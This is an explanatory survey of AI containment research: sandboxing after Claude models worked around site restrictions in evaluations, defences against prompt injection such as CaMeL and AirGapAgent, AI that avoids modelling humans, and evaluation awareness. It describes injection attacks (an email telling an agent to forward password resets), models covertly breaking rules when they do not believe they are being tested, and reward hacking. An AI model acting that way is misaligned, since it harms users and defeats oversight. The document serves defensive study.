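Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious incidents, in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents.

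According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), the suspension lasts until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to Claude persistently working around an obstacle when it should have stopped. It thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of them. But it notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so better-written tests would not solve the problem in ordinary use.

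Both restrictions mainly limit what gets out. The incidents alarmed the companies because of what the models did to other people's systems. The models had already learned a great deal about the world in pretraining, and OpenAI's models still work with the stored version of the web that Kitson described. A stored copy lets a model read most of what it could read online but not act on real websites. These boxes therefore contain a large copy of the human world, which Chalmers wanted his box to keep out.

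This makes the loss of information fairly small, but a stored web contains nothing newer than the date of the copy, so a model cannot use it to practise following current events. The copy also cannot respond to a visitor as a live site does, by processing a payment or rejecting a form, unless developers build an imitation. For Anthropic, much of the disadvantage is probably in its evaluations, because an offline test gives weaker evidence about what a model would do on the live web. Anthropic might have learned less about Claude's persistence if all of its earlier tests had been offline.

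OpenAI's restriction is also temporary for any model the company goes on to use. Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI lets its staff use it for real work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack messages. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. It tests the model's alignment and monitorability beforehand, and then relies less on isolation and more on alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

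## Withholding private data and untrusted text from AI agents

An agent that works outside a sandbox on someone's behalf needs much of the information a sandbox would keep out. To book a trip, it may have to read the user's files, web pages and emails from strangers. It may then disclose private facts that the task did not call for. It may also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

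*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that receives an email telling it to delete all of the user's emails. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as a single stream of text, so it can mistake the stranger's instructions for the user's. Attackers can also use planted instructions to steal data, for instance by telling the agent to search the mailbox for password resets and send them to an outside website.

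Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, but the model still reads them. They can also restrict what each part of the agent receives, by withholding private data from the part that talks to outsiders or withholding outsiders' text from the part that decides what to do.

### Giving an agent only the data its task needs

Data minimisation means giving an agent only the personal data that its task requires. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues base this on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should be shared only as the norms of its setting allow. For example, it is appropriate to share a list of medications with a doctor's office but not with a restaurant. A fixed list of data to withhold would not work, because most facts are appropriate to share in some settings.

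An attacker can get an agent to reveal private data by lying about the setting, a tactic called context hijacking. In one example, an agent was booking a restaurant table when the other party claimed that aliens had invaded and that the agent had to reveal the user's age to save the Earth. The agent sometimes revealed it.

AirGapAgent divides the work between two language models:

1. The user describes the task, such as booking a table for dinner.
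2. A minimiser sees this description and the user's full profile, and selects the facts that the task needs.
3. A conversational model receives only those facts and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the agent can ask the user to approve it.

In symbols, where M is the minimiser and A is the conversational model:

selected facts = M(task, full profile)

answer = A(question, task, selected facts)

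The restaurant's question goes to A but not to M, so no question can change which facts M selects. By the data processing inequality, the answers cannot reveal more about the profile than the selected facts and the task description do.

The researchers tested the design on synthetic profiles and eight tasks, such as booking a table and answering a recruiter's questions. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, labelled which facts were appropriate for each task, and the researchers checked the labels. The table covers the six easier tasks, and every question included a hijacking attempt. "Protected" is the share of inappropriate questions that failed to extract the fact, and "answered" is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly.

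| Model | Protected, ordinary agent | Protected, AirGapAgent | Answered, ordinary agent | Answered, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% |

Nearly all of AirGapAgent's benefit came from resisting attacks. When the other party asked honestly, the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94.4% of private facts and AirGapAgent protected 97.2%, but AirGapAgent answered only 88.7% of appropriate questions, down from 98.9%.

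The minimiser still has to determine what data a task needs, and it does this badly when the user describes the task vaguely. When the researchers gave only a task's general area, such as health care or recommendations, protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. The conversational model can also infer what the minimiser withheld. In a harder test with open-ended questions, the minimiser withheld the user's gender in 73% of the cases where sharing it was inappropriate, but the agent declined to state it in only 39%. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address can be a proxy for name and gender.

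Later work has improved the filter. *Minim* (2026) describes a small model that runs on the user's side and is trained to remove unneeded parts of a web page before the agent sees it. It let through 12% of page elements, with a leakage score of 0.101. Llama-3-8B, a general language model prompted to do the same job, let through 27.6% and scored 0.206.

Even a good filter does not help if the agent can get the data another way. *GapLeak* (2026) tested six models in three agent frameworks and found that agents disclosed sensitive data mainly because they lacked some information and could still reach more sensitive sources. Instructing the agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the leaks, and they completed fewer tasks.

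Some facts are also harder to recognise as private. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gives the example of an agent built on GPT-6 Astra that disclosed sensitive details unnecessarily when a human resources employee asked it to send an update about a job candidate. Across its tests, agents protected obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, much better than less clear-cut details, such as a person's preferences. A simple rule can spot a card number in any document but can't settle whether a preference is private, because that depends on who is asking.

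### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Find Bob's address in my latest email and send him the budget." An attacker wrote that email and included an instruction to forward the user's password resets to the attacker, along with a false claim that the attacker's address is Bob's new one. An ordinary agent reads the email before choosing its next action, so it could forward the password resets, send the budget to the attacker, or do both.

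Willison's 2023 proposal divides the agent into three parts. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees the email. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $EMAIL and gives the privileged model only that name.
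2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address from $EMAIL. The controller shows the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $ADDRESS.
3. The privileged model asks to send the budget to $ADDRESS. The controller fills in the address and sends it.

The instruction to forward password resets now fails, because the only model that reads it cannot search or send anything. The false address still works, because the email can influence the values the agent uses in its actions, though not which actions it takes.

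Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and proposed CaMeL to fix it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the budget task, it might write:

```
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
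budget = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as recording where the value came from and who may read it. The address comes from an untrusted email, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here the policy might allow an email only if the recipient is a known contact who may read the attachment. The attacker's address fails this check, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

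| Component | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The user's request | Write the plan |
| Quarantined model | The email | Return an address |
| Interpreter | The plan, the values and their labels | Run the tool calls that the policy allows |

When a program combines several values, the result has to keep the restrictions on all of them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list a document's authorised readers, with the rule:

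readers of a combined document = (readers of the first) ∩ (readers of the second)

If Ana and Bob may read the meeting notes, and Ana and Carla may read the salary list, only Ana may read a summary of both.

The same division can protect private data from the company that runs the privileged model, since that model never receives the user's files or emails. Willison notes that the quarantined model's tasks are easier, so it could be a smaller model running on the user's own computer.

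### How many attacks fail and how many tasks survive

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle email, files, chat, banking and travel. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and attempted the same 96 tasks.

The undefended agent resisted 99.8% of 935 ordinary injections, so the defences had little room to improve on it. The researchers therefore added 108 attacks that disguise false data as trusted data instead of giving instructions. For example, the body of one email might imitate a second email from a colleague.

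| Defence | Data attacks that failed | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 50.9% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 71.3% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 100% | 36.5% |

Random field names make it harder for an attacker to imitate the format of trusted data, and Progent checks each tool call against a policy. Both defenses stopped many attacks with little loss in task completion. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack but made the agent fail more than half of the tasks it could complete undefended.

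Separating the two models without using labels stopped 75.0% of the data attacks. The rest made the quarantined model extract the wrong value. CaMeL's normal mode, which does use labels, stopped only 76.9%. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the untrusted label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value.

Strict mode also labels results according to the choices that produced them. Suppose a plan sends one of two fixed messages depending on whether the user's bank balance is above $10,000. Neither message contains the balance, so a check that tracks only the data used in each message would allow both, but the recipient could infer from the message whether the balance is above $10,000. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that leaks information through its branching even though every tool call passes such a check.

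Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, a Microsoft system that also uses labels but chooses its actions one at a time. FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only when showing it would restrict what the planner could do next. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Under enforced policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, it did 6.3% worse than the basic planner, so the extra machinery itself modestly reduces performance.

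The high resistance to ordinary injections is partly due to the age of the attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every attack in a selection of older cases, but 17.5% of attacks in newly generated cases succeeded. With CaMeL, 2.5% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out suspected injections, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 cases.

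Given those figures, most users would probably prefer the filter. But an attacker can keep rewording an injection until the filter misses it. Dongol cites work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) distinguishes filters, which screen what an agent reads, from system-level defences such as CaMeL, which limit what it can do. If those limits are correctly enforced, rewording an injection is not enough to get past them.

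### What holds by construction

Each design combines a guarantee that follows from its structure with a decision that a model or a person could get wrong.

| Design | What the structure guarantees | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | Outsiders cannot influence which facts the minimiser selects | Whether it selects the right facts |
| Two models without labels | Untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan | Whether the quarantined model extracts the right values |
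| CaMeL | Untrusted values cannot go where the policy forbids | Whether the policy is right, and what the user approves |

These guarantees also assume that the software works as designed, and the labels lost in CaMeL's normal mode show that this assumption can fail. Asking the user for approval is not a reliable fallback either. Willison warns that people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. Choi's team also found that three coding agents asked for approval before merging malicious code, but their explanations relied on the attacker's false data and made the merge look safe.

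Dongol's machine-checked proofs show what a simple restriction can guarantee, using a comparison with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it beyond what the reference agent would reveal. If a user wants the agent to send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra, but one that obtains a password reset code does, because the reference agent would never send it.

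Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool that an injection could use. The result holds for any plan, but it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that secrets do not affect when the model follows an injection. It covers what the attacker can learn from the agent's messages, but not from their exact timing.

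The agent could no longer complete the budget task, which requires it to send something after reading an email. Dongol's definition does not count this as a failure, because the reference agent loses the same tools. An agent that could do nothing would be perfectly secure, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. For instance, it can verify that no path through the plan sends a message to an untrusted recipient. If the check fails, the privileged model receives the faulty path and can write a new plan. This feedback is safe because the agent has not yet read any untrusted text. However, the check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

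### When the plan depends on the text

Some tasks cannot be planned without reading the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and final response would solve it whatever the data contain, and data-dependent otherwise.

The budget task is data-dependent because the right address varies between emails. But the steps are always the same, so the quarantined model can supply the address as a value. A request to complete today's tasks from a to-do list is harder. One item might require a payment and another a calendar entry, so the planner's choice of tools has to depend on what the list contains. If the planner reads the list itself, anyone who can edit the list can influence its actions.

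One compromise is to let the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of answers. Willison's original pattern allows this when the controller can verify that the answer is one of the permitted categories. *Kaer* (2026) uses the same idea to revise plans during a task. Other agents can report why a step failed, but only by choosing from a list of conditions that the developers wrote in advance. A choice from eight conditions carries at most 3 bits, too little for a new instruction. An attacker can still cause the wrong choice, so every option has to lead to an acceptable outcome.

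A planner can also prepare for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model never sees the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner or a login page. Quarantined models examine the screen and answer yes-or-no questions that determine which branch runs. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

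The researchers used OSWorld, a collection of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. An undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed 109 automatically checked tasks. The isolated version completed 28% of those 109 on its first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts, but a user would benefit from the higher rate only if they knew which attempt had worked.

Branches also let attackers influence which of a plan's actions run, although attackers still cannot add actions to it. Foerster and colleagues disguised advertisements as cookie pop-ups, and the agent clicked on them, opening a website of the attacker's choice. Checking the page's underlying code stopped the simplest version of the attack but not a more elaborate one. Having other models check each click did not solve the problem either, because stricter checks caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless tasks.

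## Building AI that knows little about people

An agent that never sees its user's age or emails may still know a lot about people in general, because the language model inside it learned from human text. It could use that knowledge to mislead the people who check its work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to look for ways to build powerful AI that does not model people at all.

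Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean any part of a system that represents how people think, behave or judge things, such as a predictor of whether people would approve of an outcome. Many plans for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match human reasoning in any field, depend on such models. Nobody can write down everything that people value, so these plans have the system learn it from people's choices, statements or ratings. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their case against human models decisive, but they think designers should decide early whether to use them, because a system that models people has to do it very well.

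### The independent audit

Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its public transport. Engineers first run the system in a sandbox on data about imaginary cities, including some very strange ones. The designs look sensible, and the system supports them with arguments and statistics. The engineers must then decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the answer depends on whether the system models people. The engineers can only judge how good a design looks. A system that knows about transport but not about engineers has few ways to make a design look good except by making it good. A system that also knows what engineers find convincing can use that knowledge to make a bad design look good, which may be easier than producing a good one.

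Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about engineers, they might approve only 10% of the bad ones. Then

chance that an approved design is good = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If the system can make bad designs so convincing that the engineers approve 90% of those too, the chance falls back to 50%, where it stood before the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

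Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. Engineers who see a flawed design will reject it, adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose flaws they cannot see. This pressure acts only when people revise the system, so Kumar and Garrabrant consider it weaker than the pressure from a system that models people, which can tailor every design to their judgement.

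The calculation also assumes that knowledge of people does not improve the designs. But a planner needs to know when passengers travel and how far they will walk to a stop. If this knowledge raised the share of good designs from 50% to 95%, an approved design would be good 95% of the time, even if the audit caught nothing. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks in which knowledge of people helps with persuasion but not with the work itself.

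There is some evidence that systems learn to exploit human judgement. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites two sets of experiments in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. But the models had already learned a lot about people in pretraining, so the experiments are better evidence about the danger of rewarding approval than about the effect of removing that knowledge.

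### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Even a sound design can go wrong if programmers make a mistake in building it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the worst mistakes involve information about people. If a bug reverses a system's objective, a system meant to solve abstract puzzles will avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences will seek out whatever people most want to avoid.

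In 2019, OpenAI described a small accident of this kind in its own work. A bug reversed the reward for a language model in training. Because the bug also reversed a second term, the text did not turn into gibberish. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit writing, so the model learned to write nothing else.

Knowledge of human psychology would also help a system hide its activities or anticipate its security staff's mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that predicts people into one that manipulates them. One reader objected that a police department could train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will go unsolved without bringing it much closer to committing the perfect crime. The objection works for a narrow predictor with no goals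 of its own, but less well for an AGI.

Someone could also try to control a system that cares about human values by threatening to harm what it values. Any system with goals has this weakness, but nobody would need to hurt people to threaten one that cared only about puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative concerns. A detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and Bostrom calls mistreating such a being "mind crime". Also, because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might develop a component that pursues its own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

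### What a system loses without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to use such a system well. A superhuman theorem prover would not make the world better by itself. People would have to turn what they want into problems stated without reference to people, and they tend to leave out things they care about. For instance, an instruction to minimise average journey time might produce a transport network that ignores a remote district. A system that understood people could fill such gaps.

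An AI can also learn about people from its task. Transport systems serve people, so it is hard to describe a transport problem without revealing something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever designed them. These traces are proxies, like the clues to gender in an anonymous résumé, but hiding everything about people means finding far more of them than hiding gender alone.

Finally, copying human reasoning may be the best way to perform well at many tasks, and information about human preferences may be hard to separate from that reasoning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger version of this point in reply to the essay. A system needs information to pick out the behaviour people want from a vast number of possibilities. Each bit of information halves that number, so 20 bits would narrow a million possibilities down to about one. A system with enough bits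 to do what people want across many tasks would, in effect, have a good model of people.

On this view, developers can avoid human models only by building less useful systems, and their competitors may not do the same. Shah thought the plan could work if one developer was far ahead of the rest, which seemed particularly unlikely, or with strong global coordination, on which Shah had no firm view. The argument is weaker for narrow tasks such as theorem proving, where the system needs very little information about what people want because the statement of the theorem defines success.

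### How oversight teaches a system about people

In a 2021 discussion with Shah, Garrabrant's new main argument was that overseers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. They would find it much harder to tell whether a system meant to think about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people could therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. This also clarifies the claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. The two are close in the sense that an overseer would struggle to tell them apart, whether or not one is likely to turn into the other.

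Shah replied that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who trains it. A physics system can learn little about people even if human experts provide the feedback, while a marketing system has to learn about them no matter who trains it.

Many safety plans make it hard to keep a system ignorant about people, because they ask people to judge its reasoning as well as its answers. Feedback on answers can contain almost no information about people, as when an experiment confirms or refutes a prediction. But when overseers judge the system's reasoning to catch manipulation, their feedback also teaches it what they notice, accept and reject, which is some of what it would need to know to manipulate them.

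Shah had not appreciated this point before the conversation and largely accepted it for physics. As a rough illustration, Shah suggested that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a marketing system only about 1% more.

Removing that feedback creates a different risk. The system would have to discover by trial and error how to reason, much as evolution did, and might arrive at methods nobody understands. Garrabrant was unsure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah judged that plans involving human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

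They also discussed how long the protection would last. Shah thought a physics system somewhat more capable than humans might know too little about people to trick them. But a far more capable system seeking more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, and could quickly learn about people.

### Hiding people from a system that answers questions

Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered a more specific use of the idea. A developer might train a model to answer questions by rewarding it for matching people's answers, in the hope that it learns to report what it knows. The model might instead learn to predict what a person would say.

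For example, a model might have sensor data that reveal a crack in a bridge that human inspectors would miss. If someone asks whether the bridge is safe, an honest model outputs "no", while a model that predicts people's answers outputs "yes". Both models give the same answers to every question that people get right, so a developer cannot use those questions to tell which model they have. When people get the answer wrong, the training rewards the model that predicts their answer.

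If a model knew little about people, predicting them would be harder, and training might favour honest answers. Christiano examined this proposal and concluded that it probably would not work. Anything people make is evidence of how they think, so the model's surroundings would reveal some information about them. A moderate amount of this information might be harmless, but it could also produce a model that answers partly from its own knowledge and partly by predicting people.

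Hiding the surroundings would not be enough either. To answer, the model has to translate what it knows into concepts that people use, and a developer cannot hide the answers it is trained on. Those answers contain enough information to work out how people see the world.

Christiano also objected more broadly to relying on a fixed set of secrets while AI systems become better at inferring them. Cryptographers call such reliance on secrecy "security through obscurity" and prefer systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about the method except a secret key. Similarly, Christiano preferred training methods that would work even if the model understood both people and its own training. But Christiano was willing to return to hiding information if other approaches failed, because it would defeat the particular arguments that had made honest answers look hard to achieve.

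It would also be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. A comment below Christiano's post discusses training a second model to extract facts about people from the first model's internal states, while training the first model to prevent this. The test is meaningless if the second model already contains those facts. Researchers can avoid this problem with an attribute such as race, which varies from patient to patient, so a model that predicts it correctly each time must be getting the information from the x-ray. Human nature in general does not vary in this way, and nobody can repeat the training in other worlds where people are different to see whether the model changes.

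### AI limited to science and engineering

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in these fields and use tools to inspect its internal workings, to make sure it was not modeling anything else. Such a system would be much less able to deceive people than one with a detailed understanding of them.

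The inspection is essential because a sufficiently capable model might still develop goals that conflict with human interests. Hubinger also pointed out that a model that never thinks about people could create another model that does. Developers would have to prevent the first model from pursuing goals at all, or limit its goals to its immediate task.

Hubinger thought that solving purely scientific problems, such as protein folding, could bring enormous economic benefits. Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as proof that some of this work does not require a model of people.

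The main drawback of STEM AI is that it could not help researchers align later systems with human values, because its safety depends on its not thinking about humans. It might even add to the danger by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Hubinger suggested directing it towards inventions that could help with alignment, such as a simulation of a whole human brain, but was unsure whether this would work.

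### Systems that learn without human text

Today's leading language models are far from this ideal because they learn from human text and human feedback. Removing only the text about AI from their training data, as some developers propose, would leave nearly all of their knowledge of people in place. Systems that learn without human text have much narrower abilities.

One of the purest examples comes from Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*. Their agent works in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "not" and "implies". It starts with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". The agent learns as follows:

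1. It picks a theorem it has already found and tries to prove it again.
2. If it reaches a different theorem along the way, it keeps that one as a new goal and learns from the steps that led there, so even a failed attempt can be useful.
3. At the end of each round, it selects general theorems that it still finds hard to prove, and adds them as building blocks for later proofs.

After six rounds the agent had 38 of these building blocks and had discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems it had never trained on. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, solved about 23% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison favours the agent, which had taken up to 8.6 million steps in this one system of logic, while GPT-5 had a single attempt at each problem. Giving the agent's building blocks to GPT-5 improved its results. The agent works only in propositional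 logic, and Ota and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in richer parts of mathematics.

In geometry, systems trained without human-written problems can reach a much higher level. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system whose language models trained on about 300 million theorems. The program that generated them drew random diagrams and deduced everything it could from them, and it was designed to use no problems written by people. The system solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, slightly more than the average gold medallist. Without the language models, its logical engine could solve only 16.

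AlphaGeometry2 does use some human text, however, because it combines models trained from scratch with models first trained on mathematical texts. The two kinds learned slightly different skills, and the system solved more problems with both. This suggests that leaving out human text slightly reduces performance in geometry, where a computer can generate unlimited examples and check every proof.

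A system can also work without learned models. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that explain a set of examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combining it with a neural network that had won the previous year's contest raised the score on the contest's own puzzles to 31.53%. AlexNot does not learn from human text, but its designers based its pattern-matching rules on ideas about human cognition, so its design still contains some information about people.

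Some new companies hope to go much further. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by former DeepMind researcher David Silver, has raised $1.1 billion. Its mission is to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company plans to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Oak Lab, co-founded by reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, has a similar goal, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

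These companies want to leave out human text to make AI more capable, but that would not necessarily keep their systems ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI was much less likely to develop models of humans if it trained in an artificially generated virtual world. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that no simulator can match the complexity of the real world, so an agent has to keep learning from experience. An agent learning in the real world would encounter people.

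## Removing what a model could learn about AI and its own tests

Preventing a language model from learning about people would require removing most of its training data. A much narrower proposal is to remove only the text about AI, such as papers on how developers test models, discussions of how a model might deceive them, and stories about murderous computers. The hope is that a model trained without this text may be worse at recognising safety tests and less likely to imitate accounts of treacherous AI.

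### Situational awareness and evaluation awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether people are training, testing or using it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple check in which a model is told to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that responds in German has applied a fact about itself. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to describe its situation, it correctly inferred that it was in a study of AI self-awareness, although the prompt hadn't mentioned one.

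*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels:

1. The model can identify itself as an AI.
2. It can distinguish between contexts, such as a test and real use.
3. It understands how its developers train it and what they reward.
4. It reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, for instance whether developers will modify it.
5. It predicts its own behaviour and the limits of its own reasoning.

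Some of this knowledge is useful. A model that knows it is an AI with no internet connection can tell a user it cannot check today's news. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, belongs to the second level. It worries developers because they rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in real use.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of evaluation awareness. In the verbalised form, the model mentions the test in the reasoning it writes before answering. The unverbalised form shows up only in the model's internal activity, which researchers can measure much less reliably.

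Models often behave differently when they show awareness of being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, tested Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, chosen because they most often made it mention a test. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning treated it as a test of its safety. This is only a correlation, and some requests may be more likely to prompt both suspicion and refusal.

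Experiments also provide evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, Hobbhahn describes how researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model covertly broke rules more often when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less often when they inserted them.

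### Acting on facts from training documents

Filtering training data can help only if the removed documents would have affected the model's behaviour. Documents can affect behaviour even when nothing in the prompt refers to them. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant fact comes from training, not from the prompt.

Suppose some training documents say that a certain chatbot always answers in German, but include no examples of its answers. A model trained on them and capable of out-of-context reasoning may answer in German when a user tells it that it is that chatbot and asks in English about the weather. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could pass a test after training only on a description of it. A document explaining how developers check for deception could therefore help a model pass the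 check, even if the model had never seen an example of it.

Documents can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with passing tests. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The documents did not demonstrate how to reward hack, but the models did it more or less often afterwards depending on the documents' content.

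This supports the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, that stories and warnings about badly behaved AI make real AI behave worse. If a prompt casts a pretrained model as an AI assistant, the model continues the text as such a character might, and much of its training text about AI characters involves deception or revolt. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) mentions Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem could grow once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AI, because human writing about superhuman AI is especially negative.

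### Millidge's proposal

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed removing texts about AI from training data to make deception harder. To pass its tests, a model with secret goals would have to get a lot right the first time. It would need to know that it was in training, that its developers would probably shut it down if they discovered its goals, what behaviour they hoped to see, and how to tell a test from real use. If the developers also inspected its internal workings, it would need to know roughly how their inspection methods worked.

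Most of this information is on the internet, but Millidge argued that a model could not work it out from a small amount of unrelated data. The crudest filter would drop LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety, along with the main online archive of machine-learning papers. Millidge guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material. Some writers already label their posts with a "canary string", a unique code that lets developers find and exclude them, but this works only for posts whose authors add one.

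Millidge expected large gains in safety with almost no loss of general ability, because the safety websites make up a tiny fraction of a dataset with trillions of words. The effect of removing the machine-learning papers was less certain, because training on computer code seems to improve a model's general reasoning, and technical papers might do the same.

One objection to filtering is that developers want AI to help with alignment research, which a filtered model would know little about. Millidge proposed training the model without this material, checking that it was safe, and only then teaching it alignment research in a separate stage under close monitoring. Developers would still withhold the most sensitive documents, such as their exact test procedures. This plan depends heavily on the safety check before the separate stage, because once the model has studied alignment research, it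 knows much of what the filter was hiding, and later tests lose that protection.

Another objection is that a very capable model could infer what the filter had removed. Millidge accepted that this might happen, but thought the filter would probably still make some difference and that its drawbacks were small enough to justify trying it.

### A filter for AI-related text

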